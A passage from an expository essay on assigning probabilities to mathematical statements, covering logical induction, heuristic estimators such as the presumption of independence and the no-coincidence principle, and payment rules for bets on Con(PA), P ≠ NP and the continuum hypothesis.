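If P = NP, the claims Aₙ are false from some n onwards, because a fast program that solves the problem exists. But PA might not prove that the program never fails, since showing this may require checking infinitely many networks. In that case, the theorems do not guarantee that the prices of these claims fall to 0, so we cannot infer P ≠ NP from high prices alone.

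The theorems about calibration and frequencies concern averages over infinite lists of decidable sentences, so they do not justify a price of 95 cents for P ≠ NP.

More is known about the Riemann hypothesis, for which Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof in November 2026. If Lean's theory is consistent, PA does not refute the hypothesis, so the limit for an inductor over PA is above 0. It is 1 if PA proves the hypothesis and below 1 if PA does not, even though Lean's theory proves it. An inductor over Lean's theory must converge to 1. Lagarias's inequality breaks the hypothesis into finite cases. For any computable f, the price that an inductor over PA assigns on day n to "the inequality holds for every number up to f(n)" converges to $1.

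### Which theorems cover which sentences

The table lists the assumptions that Garrabrant and colleagues state for their main theorems, with PA as the theory. All the theorems assume that PA is consistent. A "fast list" is a list of sentences whose nth entry a program can write in time polynomial in n. The last column describes what one can conclude about sentences whose status nobody knows.

| Theorem | Assumptions | Provable or refutable | Independent | Unsettled |
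|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Any sentence | Price converges | Price converges | Price converges |
| Limit Coherence | Any sentences | Limit is 1 or 0 | Limits obey the laws of probability | Limits obey the laws of probability |
| Non-Dogmatism, Occam bounds | PA does not refute the sentence (limit above 0) or does not prove it (limit below 1) | Only one half applies, and it adds nothing | Limit is strictly between 0 and 1 | Each half applies if its assumption holds |
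| Uniform Non-Dogmatism | A program can list the sentences, and together they are consistent with PA | Adds nothing for theorems | One positive minimum for all of them | Applies if they are consistent with PA |
| Closure Under Conditioning | One sentence or a fast list, added as axioms | Adding a theorem changes no limit | Gives an inductor over the larger theory | Useful if the larger theory is consistent |
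| Preemptive Learning | Fast list | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Exclusive and exhaustive lists | A fixed number of fast lists, where PA proves that exactly one nth sentence is true | Day-n prices add up to about $1 | Same | Same |
| Provability Induction | Fast list, with all sentences provable or all refutable | Day-n prices converge to 1 or 0 | Does not apply | Unknown whether it applies |
| Calibration and unbiasedness | Fast list of decidable sentences | Applies | Does not apply | Unknown whether it applies |
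| Pseudorandom frequencies | Fast list of decidable sentences, pseudorandom with frequency p | Day-n prices converge to p | Does not apply | Unknown whether it applies |
| Finite consistency | Any computable f | Day-n price of "no contradiction within f(n) symbols" converges to 1 | Does not cover Con(PA) itself | Applies to another theory, such as ZFC, if it is consistent |
| Halting within f(n) steps | Fast list of programs that never halt, and any computable f | Day-n price of "halts within f(n) steps" converges to 0 | Does not cover "halts" without a time limit | Applies if the programs never halt |

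## Estimating mathematical facts by heuristic argument

A logical inductor learns from the results of many bets, and the theorems about it do not determine what estimate it should give for a particular number at a given time. Mathematicians often estimate a single quantity more directly, from its definition.

### The chance that a number is prime

Suppose someone writes down a number N close to 10¹⁰⁰ and asks whether it is prime. PA either proves or refutes "N is prime", so a coherent reasoner gives it a probability of 0 or 1. Yuan suggests a probability of 1/ln N for someone who has not yet tried dividing N by anything. By the prime number theorem, about one in ln N numbers of that size is prime, and ln 10¹⁰⁰ is about 230, so the estimate is about 1/230, or 0.43 percent.

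The person then finds that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide N. A fraction 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 = 4/15 of all numbers pass these three checks. Every prime near 10¹⁰⁰ passes, so primes are 15/4 = 3.75 times as common among the numbers that pass as among all numbers. The estimate rises to 3.75/230, or about 1.6 percent. If no prime up to a million divides N, the same reasoning gives about 11 percent.

The probability changed between these estimates because the person did three short divisions, not because they observed anything new about the world. The results of those divisions followed from N's digits. A full primality test, which takes a computer a fraction of a second for a number this size, would move the probability to 0 or 1.

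### Undiscovered Fermat primes

Fermat numbers have the form Fₙ = 2^(2ⁿ) + 1. The first five, 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, are prime. Leonhard Euler showed in 1732 that the next one, F₅, is 641 × 6,700,417. *Expect at most one billionth of a new Fermat Prime!* (Boklan and Conway, 2016) estimates how many Fermat primes remain to be found. At the time, mathematicians knew that F₅ to F₃₂ were composite. F₃₃ has more than 2.5 billion digits, and nobody knew whether it was prime.

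A typical number of the size of Fₙ is prime with probability about 1.4/2ⁿ. But Fermat numbers are not typical. Every prime factor of Fₙ is one more than a multiple of 2ⁿ⁺², so no small prime can divide it, which makes it more likely to be prime. On the other hand, primes of this special form seem to divide Fermat numbers unusually often. Boklan and Conway argue that the two effects nearly cancel, and that Fₙ is prime with probability at most about 4/2ⁿ. The expected number of new Fermat primes is then at most

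4/2³³ + 4/2³⁴ + 4/2³⁵ + … = 1/2³⁰,

which is just under one billionth.

The exact figure depends on which power of 2 is used in part of the calculation, which counts primes that are one more than a multiple of 2²ⁿ. Boklan and Conway acknowledge that a higher power would give a smaller bound, but they reject it because it would require a longer interval around Fₙ than their model allows. A rougher formula in the same paper, which uses only the absence of small factors, gives a total of about 15 billionths. The argument therefore supports "very few, and probably none" better than it supports the figure of one billionth.

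It also relies on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, .... According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge's Lean archive also establishes a generalisation of the hypothesis, which may cover this assumption. The assumption that Boklan and Conway call the Uniformity Conceit would remain. They take anything that holds in almost all cases to be very probable in any particular case, unless there is a good reason for it to fail.

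### The presumption of independence

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to turn heuristic argument into a general method. They did the work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies AI safety. The presumption is that if we have estimates of P(A) and P(B) but know nothing about how A and B are related, we should estimate P(A and B) as P(A) × P(B), and revise that estimate if we later find a connection.

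The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near x is prime with probability 1/ln x, so if "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x below a million gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs.

The two events have some obvious connections. If x is odd, so is x + 2, which doubles the estimate. For one x in three, neither x nor x + 2 is a multiple of 3. Independence would give 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so this correction multiplies the estimate by 3/4. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and so on bring the overall factor to about 1.32 and the estimate to about 8,250. The true number is 8,169.

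Such an estimate can be wrong by chance. It predicts about 1.6 pairs of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, and there are four. It can also be wrong because of an unnoticed connection. The uncorrected argument predicts, with probability 1, infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, because it ignores the fact that one number in each pair is even. Christiano and colleagues stress that the probabilities reflect only the uncertainty from chance.

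The argument also gives probability 1 to the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many such pairs. Only weaker results have been proved. According to *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (凤凰网, 2026, in Chinese), three results within a week lowered the proven upper bound on the smallest gap that occurs infinitely often from 246 to 186. The last came from OpenAI's GPT-6 on 3 September 2026.

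### What a heuristic estimator takes in and returns

A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and reports whether the proof is valid. A heuristic estimator would take a formal definition of a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return the best estimate of the quantity given those arguments. It would not search for arguments itself. To estimate the probability of a sentence, one gives the estimator the definition of a quantity that is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false.

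Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, give the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, each should be estimated at 4.5, the average digit, which gives 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. After twenty such proofs, one for each digit, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

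The 2022 paper asks for six properties:

- Constants: the estimate of a fixed number, such as 7, is that number.
- Linearity: the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Respect for proofs: a proof that X is at least 0 can be turned into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- Irrelevance: an argument that has nothing to do with X does not change the estimate of X.
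- Order: repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing.
- Independence: if no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of the two estimates.

The irrelevance and independence properties are still informal. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their main open problem is whether some estimator can accept intuitively valid arguments from independence without also accepting spurious ones.

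Simple candidates have easy counterexamples. For example, an estimator that always returns the midpoint of the range that proofs allow violates linearity. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with nothing else known. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so their estimates should add up to 1, but the midpoint rule gives each of them 1/2, for a total of 2. The best candidate in the 2022 paper tracks selected correlations and treats everything else as independent. It violates respect for proofs because it sometimes gives a negative estimate for the average of a square.

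Linearity and respect for proofs conflict with another property one might want, that every valid argument brings the estimate closer to the truth. In the example with square roots, the first proof is valid but moves the estimate from 90 to 90.5, although the true sum is only 78 because the remaining digits happen to be low.

There also can't be an estimator that, for every true sentence, becomes permanently confident of it when given the right arguments. Gödel's methods let us construct a sentence G that is true exactly when no set of arguments permanently keeps the estimate for G near 1. If G is true, the estimator never becomes permanently confident of it. If G is false, some arguments make the estimator permanently confident of G, so it can't become confident of "not G", which is true.

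The 2024 paper adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, before seeing the proof about √101, it should expect its later estimate to be 90 on average, since otherwise it should already have changed its estimate. One way to formalize this is to require that the errors average to zero over a collection of problems and are uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. But the paper proves that, for one natural problem about products of random variables, computing even a linear estimator of this kind is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

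### Where independence fails

Heuristic arguments have sometimes done better than famous mathematicians. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solution in positive whole numbers. Treating fourth powers as randomly scattered numbers suggests instead that there are infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies disproved Euler's conjecture in 1988, and the smallest counterexample is

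95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

The same method gives probability 1 to a³ + b³ = c³ having a solution, even though it has none by Fermat's Last Theorem. The possible solutions are far from independent, because a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution would have to arise in this way from a smaller one. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all.

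A less obvious failure concerns the primes themselves. In 1936 Harald Cramér modelled them as a random set that includes each number n independently with probability 1/ln n. In this model, when x is large, the interval from x to x + (ln x)³ almost certainly contains close to (ln x)² primes. Near 10¹⁰⁰, that would be about 53,000 primes among 12 million numbers.

Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that the primes are less evenly distributed than Cramér's model predicts. For any fixed λ greater than 1, there are arbitrarily large values of x for which the interval from x to x + (ln x)^λ contains at least a fixed percentage more primes than expected, and others for which it contains at least a fixed percentage fewer. For λ greater than 2, the model predicts that such deviations eventually stop.

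The reason is that divisibility by small primes follows a repeating pattern. Let Q be the product of all primes up to z. A prime up to z divides mQ + j exactly when it divides j. For instance, if z = 7, then Q = 210, and the nine numbers from 210m + 2 to 210m + 10 are composite for every positive integer m.

Among the first z² numbers after a multiple of Q, the only ones with no prime factor up to z are those for which j is 1 or a prime between z and z². For large z, this stretch contains about 11 percent fewer such numbers than an average stretch of the same length, so it also contains fewer primes. Some longer stretches have a slight surplus.

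Once someone notices this pattern, they can correct for it, as we corrected the estimate for twin primes. But Maier's theorem came nearly fifty years after Cramér's model, and until then the model's probability of 1 did not reflect the risk of such a discovery.

### The no-coincidence principle

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics has a reason. If 11 percent of pi's digits were 3s, for example, he would expect an explanation, though not necessarily a proof. Because there is no sign of such an explanation, he thinks the digits are probably evenly distributed.

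A real example is Chebyshev's bias. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that, up to a given limit, primes of the form 4k + 3 usually slightly outnumber primes of the form 4k + 1. Roughly, this is because primes and their powers, taken together, divide evenly between the two forms. The squares of odd primes all have the form 4k + 1, so more of the primes themselves must have the form 4k + 3.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns Gowers's idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which can be run backwards. Each circuit takes in and outputs 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving such an output. We should expect about 1,000 cases, and the chance of none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

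Some circuits do have this property, such as the one that flips every bit. According to the conjecture, there is a fast program that accepts a short explanation for every such circuit, but for 99 percent of random circuits it accepts no explanation. If the program had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

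Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, has clarified that the principle does not cover ordinary coincidences. Ten bits can describe 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1 percent chance of occurring, about ten should occur, and Hilton would not expect each of those ten to have a reason.

*Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) suggests that the principle may be a useful guide but false in general. Mathematicians who trust it rarely find counterexamples because they avoid areas where it would fail. This is a serious objection to evidence from past successes such as Chebyshev's bias. It applies less to the conjecture about circuits, because researchers can generate circuits without choosing the ones that interest them. But ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, it is probably independent of ZFC, and so cannot be proved there, because it may be impossible to rule out that some circuit has the property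 purely by chance.

### Estimates that compete with sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center turned to the more concrete goal of estimating the outputs of neural networks better than random sampling can, as its *Competing with sampling* describes. Sampling means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. The matching sampling principle is the hypothesis that, for any type of network and any level of precision, some method that analyses the network's structure does at least as well as sampling.

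The Alignment Research Center's later *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports success for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates each layer's averages, variances and more complex statistics from those of the layer before. For networks with random weights, it reaches a given average error with less computation than sampling does.

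Trained networks are harder because training creates hidden connections that make independence assumptions fail. ARC hopes to supply these connections to the estimator as arguments, but according to the account, ARC's researchers do not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example.

### Is this just statistics?

One could object that a 1/230 chance of being prime is an ordinary statistical fact about numbers near 10¹⁰⁰. The prime number theorem gives the share of primes in that range, so estimating whether N is prime is like betting on a card from a known deck. If so, the method's success with primes is no reason to trust it where nobody has proved the share.

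This is right about N, but some heuristic estimates do not start from a known share. SHA-256 is a standard program whose 256 output bits look random. If each of the 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit inputs has an independent 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of making every output bit zero, then at least one input does so with probability 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. This is also the share of all functions of this type that output all zeros for some input, but nobody drew SHA-256 at random from those functions. The case for treating it as typical comes from following its calculation step by step and finding no bias.

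ARC's account gives an example in which the two kinds of reasoning produce different estimates. Count a whole number as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and consider the average over all numbers up to 2³⁰. Suppose we check 1,000 of them and find that 520 count as +1 and 480 as −1. A statistician would estimate the average as 40/1,000 = 0.04. A heuristic estimator that treats the numbers as independent and equally likely to count as +1 or −1 would change only the 1,000 checked terms, so its estimate would be 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

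The heuristic estimate is better here if the independence assumption is right, but it could be terrible otherwise. Christiano and colleagues accept that observations should sometimes outweigh the heuristic argument. If twin primes stopped appearing beyond some point, we should stop betting on them, even if the independence assumption implies that there are more.

There is little systematic evidence of how often heuristic arguments are right. From a sample of Wikipedia's pages on unsolved problems in number theory, Christiano and colleagues estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, and it measures how often they would find arguments convincing, not how often those arguments would be right. A logical inductor could help assess the reliability of such arguments. Christiano and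 colleagues note that it would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture when shown the heuristic argument for it, but that it could learn to trust such arguments after seeing them make good predictions.

### What the method implies about Con(PA)

A finite computation could in principle settle each of these questions about N, SHA-256 and a particular circuit, but none can confirm Con(PA). A heuristic estimator can still take Con(PA) as input, but the simplest estimate is bad. It gives each of the infinitely many PA proofs its own small chance of ending in a contradiction. Unless these chances shrink fast enough as proofs get longer, at least one proof almost certainly ends in a contradiction, so Con(PA) gets probability 0.

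The same reasoning predicts a contradiction within some finite length, whereas a logical inductor learns to expect none within any computable length. Christiano and colleagues discuss the problem for Con(ZFC) and think an estimator should probably treat any set of axioms as inconsistent until there is an argument for why it might be consistent.

Such an argument exists for PA. If the estimator respects proofs in ZFC, it assigns Con(PA) probability 1, because ZFC proves Con(PA). But this only moves the problem to Con(ZFC), which ZFC cannot prove if it is consistent. If an inaccessible cardinal exists, then the sets built up in the stages below it satisfy all of ZFC's axioms, so ZFC is consistent. Christiano and colleagues say they have no idea whether the existence of such a cardinal is heuristically plausible.

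An estimator might also trust itself, meaning that learning that a convincing argument exists affects it in the same way as seeing the argument. ZFC proves that each finite set of its own axioms is consistent, and it also proves that it can do this for every such set. A self-trusting estimator could conclude that every finite set is almost certainly consistent. Any contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so ZFC as a whole would almost certainly be consistent too. PA has the same property, so the argument would also work for Con(PA) without using ZFC.

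This reasoning doesn't work in an ordinary theory. By Löb's theorem (1955), a theory such as PA proves "if this theory proves A, then A" only when it already proves A. Christiano and colleagues see no similar obstacle for a heuristic estimator, but they call the whole discussion speculative and advise most readers to skip it. Without a working estimator, the method gives no definite probability for Con(PA) from PA's axioms alone.

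## What a bet on a mathematical statement should pay

Logical inductors can converge to different probabilities for Con(PA), and heuristic estimators do not yet give one. Part of the difficulty is that a price has a clear meaning only if buyer and seller agree on when the ticket pays. They hardly need to discuss this for a digit of pi, which can be calculated, but they do for Con(PA), which PA neither proves nor refutes.

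### Three payment rules

A $1 ticket on a sentence A could work in any of these ways:

- Payment on proof: the ticket pays $1 if and when the deductive process releases A.
- Payment on truth: the ticket is worth $1 if A is true of the ordinary whole numbers and nothing if A is false, whether or not anyone can find out.
- Valuation across worlds: the ticket is worth $1 in each plausible world where A is true and nothing in the others. A bettor has a certain gain only if the gain appears in all of them.

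Suppose the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is 7. Under payment on truth, a ticket on this statement is worth $1 from the start, though nobody knows it. Under payment on proof, it pays $1 on the day the deductive process releases the statement. That day also rules out the last plausible worlds where the digit is not 7, so the ticket is worth $1 in every world that remains plausible. If the digit is not 7, the ticket ends up worthless under every rule. As long as PA's theorems are true, the rules eventually agree on every decidable sentence and differ only in timing.

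The three payment rules never agree on Con(PA), the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. A ticket on it is worth $1 if tickets pay on truth and nothing if they pay on proof. If the ticket is valued separately in each world, it will always be worth $1 in some worlds and nothing in others.

Garrabrant and colleagues, who invented logical induction, described its shares in both ways. In an early draft dated 6 August 2016, a share pays $1 if its sentence "gets proven", although the introduction also mentions sentences that turn out to be true. In the final paper, a share is worth $1 if its sentence is true. The new wording changed the explanation more than the mathematics, since both versions use the worlds that deduction has not yet ruled out.

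Neither wording quite fits independent sentences. Suppose a market prices Con(PA) at 10 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If shares paid out on true sentences, the trader would gain 90 cents a day at no risk. But this trader does not exploit the market in the sense of the logical induction criterion, because it loses 10 cents a day in the plausible worlds where Con(PA) is false.

No program could satisfy a criterion under which bets paid according to whether the sentence is true. A trader who bought a true sentence whenever its price was below 99 cents, or any other threshold under $1, could never lose. The price of every true sentence would therefore have to converge to $1 and, by the same argument, the price of every false one to $0. Tarski's theorem rules out a program whose prices converge to the truth about all of arithmetic.

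Payment on proof, by contrast, sets too low a standard. A program can get the final value of every ticket right just by pricing each sentence at $0 until its proof appears and at $1 afterwards. Valuation across worlds is a higher standard that a program can still meet.

### The price of "one or the other"

If a ticket pays $1 only when PA proves its statement, tickets on Con(PA) and on its negation are both worthless, because PA proves neither. But "Con(PA) or not Con(PA)" is a law of classical logic, so PA proves it and a ticket on it pays $1. This violates additivity, which requires the values of the first two tickets to add up to the value of the third.

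Nobody can make a Dutch book against these prices if tickets pay only on proof. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, describes Jeff Paris's general result that prices avoid a sure loss exactly when they are a weighted average of the possible payoffs. If tickets pay on proof, the possible payoffs for tickets on A, "not A" and "A or not A" are (1, 0, 1) if A is provable, (0, 1, 1) if A is refutable and (0, 0, 1) if A is independent. If tickets pay on truth, only the first two are possible, so a bookmaker could buy the tickets on A and "not A" for nothing and collect $1 from one of them.

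Averages of such payoffs are called belief functions, or Dempster–Shafer functions. They replace additivity with weaker conditions, such as P(A or B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, interprets them as "probabilities of provability". Each of several theories has a probability, and the belief in A is the total probability of the theories that prove A.

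Pearl objects that we usually want the probability that a claim is true, not the probability that the evidence proves it. An engineer testing a circuit, for example, wants to know how likely it is that a component is faulty. Pearl does find some uses for the probability of proof. Someone planning a construction project may want the probability that shortages will force a change of design, rather than the probability that the design will change for any reason. In mathematics, someone deciding whether to spend ten years looking for a proof needs the probability that one exists, while someone who only wants to know whether PA is safe to use needs the probability that Con(PA) is true.

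Weatherson (2003), in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, also lets a bet pay only when its outcome becomes known, but he keeps additivity. In his example, one bet is that a suspect committed a murder and the other is that the suspect did not. Even if the winning ticket pays $1 plus interest for the wait, it may be reasonable to offer less than 50 cents for each, because the truth may never come out.

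To make such prices consistent, Weatherson changes the logic. In intuitionistic logic, one may assert "A or B" only if one can establish A or establish B, so "A or not A" is not a general law. Weatherson's tickets follow the same rule: a ticket on "A or B" wins only if a ticket on A wins or a ticket on B wins. He requires that

P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B),

that P(A) is at most P(B) when A implies B, and that logical truths get 1 and logical falsehoods 0. With classical logic, these are the ordinary laws of probability. With intuitionistic logic, P(A or not A) equals P(A) + P(not A), which can be less than 1.

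Weatherson supports the equation with a betting argument that compares two pairs of tickets. One pair is a ticket on A and a ticket on B, and the other is a ticket on "A or B" and a ticket on "A and B". Each pair pays nothing if neither A nor B ever becomes known, $1 if only one does, and $2 if both do. The two pairs should therefore have the same total price. Weatherson admits that valuing a collection of tickets by adding up their individual values is economically unrealistic, so the argument is a better guide to which prices are consistent than to what people should pay.

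The argument fails if a bet pays when PA proves the statement, because PA can prove that at least one of two sentences holds without proving either. For example, PA proves "Con(PA), or PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent", but it proves neither part on its own.

Paying on proof does work for Heyting arithmetic, which has the axioms of PA but uses intuitionistic logic. Heyting arithmetic proves "A or B" only when it proves A or proves B. It proves "the nth digit of pi is 7, or it is not", because a calculation shows which is true, but it does not prove "Con(PA) or not Con(PA)". The tickets on "Con(PA)", "not Con(PA)" and "Con(PA) or not Con(PA)" are therefore all worth 0.

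The table gives the final value of each ticket, assuming PA's theorems are true. The last three columns concern a sentence A that is independent of PA.

| Payment rule | Provable sentence | Refutable sentence | A | Not A | A or not A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On proof in PA | $1 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1 |
| When known, with Weatherson's rule for "or" | $1 | $0 | $0 if A stays unknown | $0 if "not A" stays unknown | $0 if both stay unknown |
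| On truth | $1 | $0 | $1 or $0 | The reverse | $1 |
| Across worlds | $1 | $0 | $1 in some worlds, $0 in others | The reverse in each world | $1 |

### An invented unsettled sentence

The payment rule also affects the price of a sentence whose status nobody knows. Suppose someone thinks an arithmetic sentence U has an 80 percent chance of being provable in PA, 5 percent of being refutable and 15 percent of being independent. They also think that, if U is independent, it has a 90 percent chance of being true.

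Under payment on truth, a ticket on U is worth

0.80 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.935,

or 93.5 cents. A ticket on "not U" is worth 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.065, or 6.5 cents, and the two add up to $1. Under payment on proof, the tickets are worth 80 and 5 cents. The missing 15 cents is the chance that neither ever pays. A ticket on "U or not U" still costs $1 in PA, but would cost 85 cents under Weatherson's rule if people eventually learned everything PA can prove about U and nothing more.

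Setting a price by valuation across worlds requires one more number. If U is independent, a logical inductor's price for it converges to some value q strictly between 0 and 1. A person who planned to sell the ticket at that price should pay 0.80 + 0.15 × q today, which is 93.5 cents if q is 0.9 and 87.5 cents if q is 0.5. This matches the price under payment on truth only if the inductor's price converges to the same 90 percent.

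Suppose someone then proves in ZFC that U is independent of PA. The truth price drops from 93.5 to 90 cents, while the proof price drops from 80 cents to zero.

The 90 percent would be wrong if U were a universal arithmetical sentence. Every such sentence that is independent of PA is true, so the truth price would be 95 cents. If the negation of U were universal, U would be false whenever it was independent, and its truth price would equal its proof price of 80 cents. The original figures therefore suit only a more complicated sentence, such as one with the form of P ≠ NP.

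One could also refund the ticket if U is independent. If x is the fair price, then x = 0.80 + 0.15x, which gives about 94 cents. *On Generalizing Kolmogorov* (Dietz 2010) discusses refunds of this kind for sentences that may lack a truth value, along with two alternatives. One pays part of the dollar when there is no truth value. If it paid half, a ticket on U would be worth 87.5 cents. The other, which Dietz prefers, pays nothing when there is no truth value, so the ticket would be worth 80 cents. He argues that in the logic he considers, only this rule guarantees that a ticket on a sentence never costs more than a ticket on something it implies.

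### What could make the price right

The 90 percent in the example needs some justification. We can compare a forecaster's probabilities for decidable sentences with the results, but PA provides no results for independent sentences.

A stronger theory can provide some evidence about the probability of U. If ZFC proves eighteen of twenty sentences that resemble U and are independent of PA, and refutes the other two, that is some evidence for a probability of 90 percent. But other extensions of PA give different results. ZFC proves Con(PA), whereas PA + not Con(PA), which is also consistent, refutes it. Using ZFC as evidence therefore assumes that its theorems about whole numbers are true.

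We can also judge a probability by its accuracy. If Con(PA) is true, a probability of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01, and a probability of 0.1 has a squared error of 0.81. By this measure, the inductor that converges to 0.9 is closer to the truth than the one that converges to 0.1, even though both satisfy the logical induction criterion. But this standard doesn't give us a way to work out the probability from PA's axioms.

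The comparison requires Con(PA) to have a definite truth value, and most mathematicians think it does. Either some finite list of symbols is a PA proof of 0 = 1, or none is. Rathjen (2019), in *The scope of Feferman's semi-intuitionistic set theories and his second conjecture*, notes that even Henri Poincaré and Hermann Weyl, who were suspicious of much of set theory, accepted the whole numbers as a definite totality.

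If a sentence is neither true nor false, it is less clear what an accurate probability would be. Williams suggests asking how strongly an all-knowing reasoner would believe it. If the answer is 0, because the sentence is not true, then the best probabilities for the sentence and its negation are both 0. If such a sentence counts as half-true, the answer may be 1/2. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who uses a logic with a third truth status, denies that this status determines what anyone should believe, so on his view the standard of accuracy does not settle which probability to assign.

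### The continuum hypothesis

The continuum hypothesis (CH) is the best-known sentence for which this matters. It states that no set of real numbers is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that if ZFC is consistent, it neither refutes nor proves CH. Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay then showed that the usual axioms asserting that very large infinite sets exist do not settle CH either.

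The set theorist Hugh Woodin has looked for other axioms that would settle the continuum hypothesis (CH). His earlier work suggested that CH is false, while his later axiom, V = Ultimate-L, would make it true. In a 2016 discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one commenter thought that, among recent decades' developments, Woodin's work was the most likely to count as a resolution, and recommended a 2006 article by Peter Koellner as a more accessible account. Koellner argued that there were reasonable ways mathematicians might settle CH, and that nobody had made a convincing case that any particular sentence could not be settled.

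Solomon Feferman disagreed. In *Is CH a definite mathematical problem?*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Feferman (1997) called his belief that CH is inherently vague a "gut feeling", but one based on history and philosophy. The history was the many failed attempts to settle CH, together with the theorem of Levy and Solovay. The philosophical reason, which Rathjen quotes from a later paper, is that CH depends on the idea of an arbitrary set. Feferman thought this idea was vague, and that making it precise would change what it was supposed to be about.

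*Feferman on inherent vagueness of CH*, a message on the same list, raises a difficulty for this view. If mathematicians one day adopted an axiom that settles CH, Feferman would have to say that they had given the sentence a new, sharper meaning, and so had not settled the original question. The message suggests intuitionism as an alternative, since an intuitionist can accept that CH has a definite meaning without assuming that it is true or false.

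Shivaram Lingamneni reaches the more limited conclusion that no current programme in set theory promises to decide CH in a genuinely realist way, though a future one might. Joel David Hamkins thinks the search is misguided. In his view there are many universes of sets, and CH holds in some and fails in others. Mathematicians already know a great deal about how to move between the two kinds. He takes that knowledge to be the answer, and thinks there is no further fact about which universe is the real one.

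For Woodin and Koellner, a ticket that pays if CH is true makes sense, and new axioms might eventually settle the bet. For Hamkins, the ticket would pay in some universes and not in others, and there is no agreed way to weigh the universes against each other. A logical inductor over ZFC would still give CH a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1, and the limits for CH and "not CH" would add up to 1. This probability would not depend on which philosopher was right, so it cannot be evidence for any of their positions.

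Feferman's position fits Weatherson's kind of probability better. Feferman proposed using classical logic for definite subjects and intuitionistic logic for the rest. In the set theory he designed for this purpose, "A or not A" holds for every sentence A of arithmetic, including Con(PA). Rathjen later proved Feferman's conjecture that the theory does not prove "CH or not CH". Weatherson's definition works for any logic. Combined with Feferman's theory, it gives "Con(PA) or not Con(PA)" probability 1 but allows a lower probability for "CH or not CH".

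### The case for one theory

The commenter in the "Logic as Probability" exchange suggested covering digits of pi, Con(PA) and P ≠ NP with a single theory of probability. The best reason to want this is that people have to bet on unsettled sentences before they know whether those sentences are decidable or independent. If each kind had its own theory, nobody could tell which to use for P ≠ NP.

Another reason is that a sentence of one kind can imply a sentence of another. If NP ≠ coNP, then P ≠ NP. Suppose someone prices NP ≠ coNP at 90 cents by its chance of being true, and P ≠ NP at 80 cents by its chance of being provable. A trader can sell the first ticket and buy the second, keeping 10 cents. If both tickets pay on truth, the second pays whenever the first does, so the trader is certain to profit by at least 10 cents. Using a single payment rule for all sentences prevents this.

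A critic can reply that two equal probabilities may mean different things. Suppose an inductor assigns 10 percent to a remote digit of pi being 7 and also converges to 10 percent for Con(PA). If the remote digits are unpredictable, the first figure reflects how often such sentences are true, while the second depends on the choice of inductor. Someone who sold tickets at these prices, each paying $1 if its statement is true, would roughly break even over many digits but lose 90 cents on every Con(PA) ticket.

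Ordinary probability has the same feature. Its laws apply both to a coin tossed a thousand times and to one never tossed, although the evidence for the two probabilities is very different. One set of rules can cover all sentences without determining all their probabilities equally well. This is a fair defence of uniform rules, but it means that a user needs to know how well a price is determined as well as the price itself.

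The same market can supply some of the missing information by also pricing the sentences "PA proves U" and "PA refutes U". If all tickets paid on truth, these two would be priced at 80 and 5 cents in the example, and U itself at 93.5 cents. An inductor over PA only approximates these prices. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so PA proves "if PA is inconsistent, then PA proves U". If the inductor's limit for Con(PA) is 0.9, its limit for "PA proves U" is therefore at least 0.1, even when U is independent and a ticket paying on proof is worth nothing.

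### The case for separate theories

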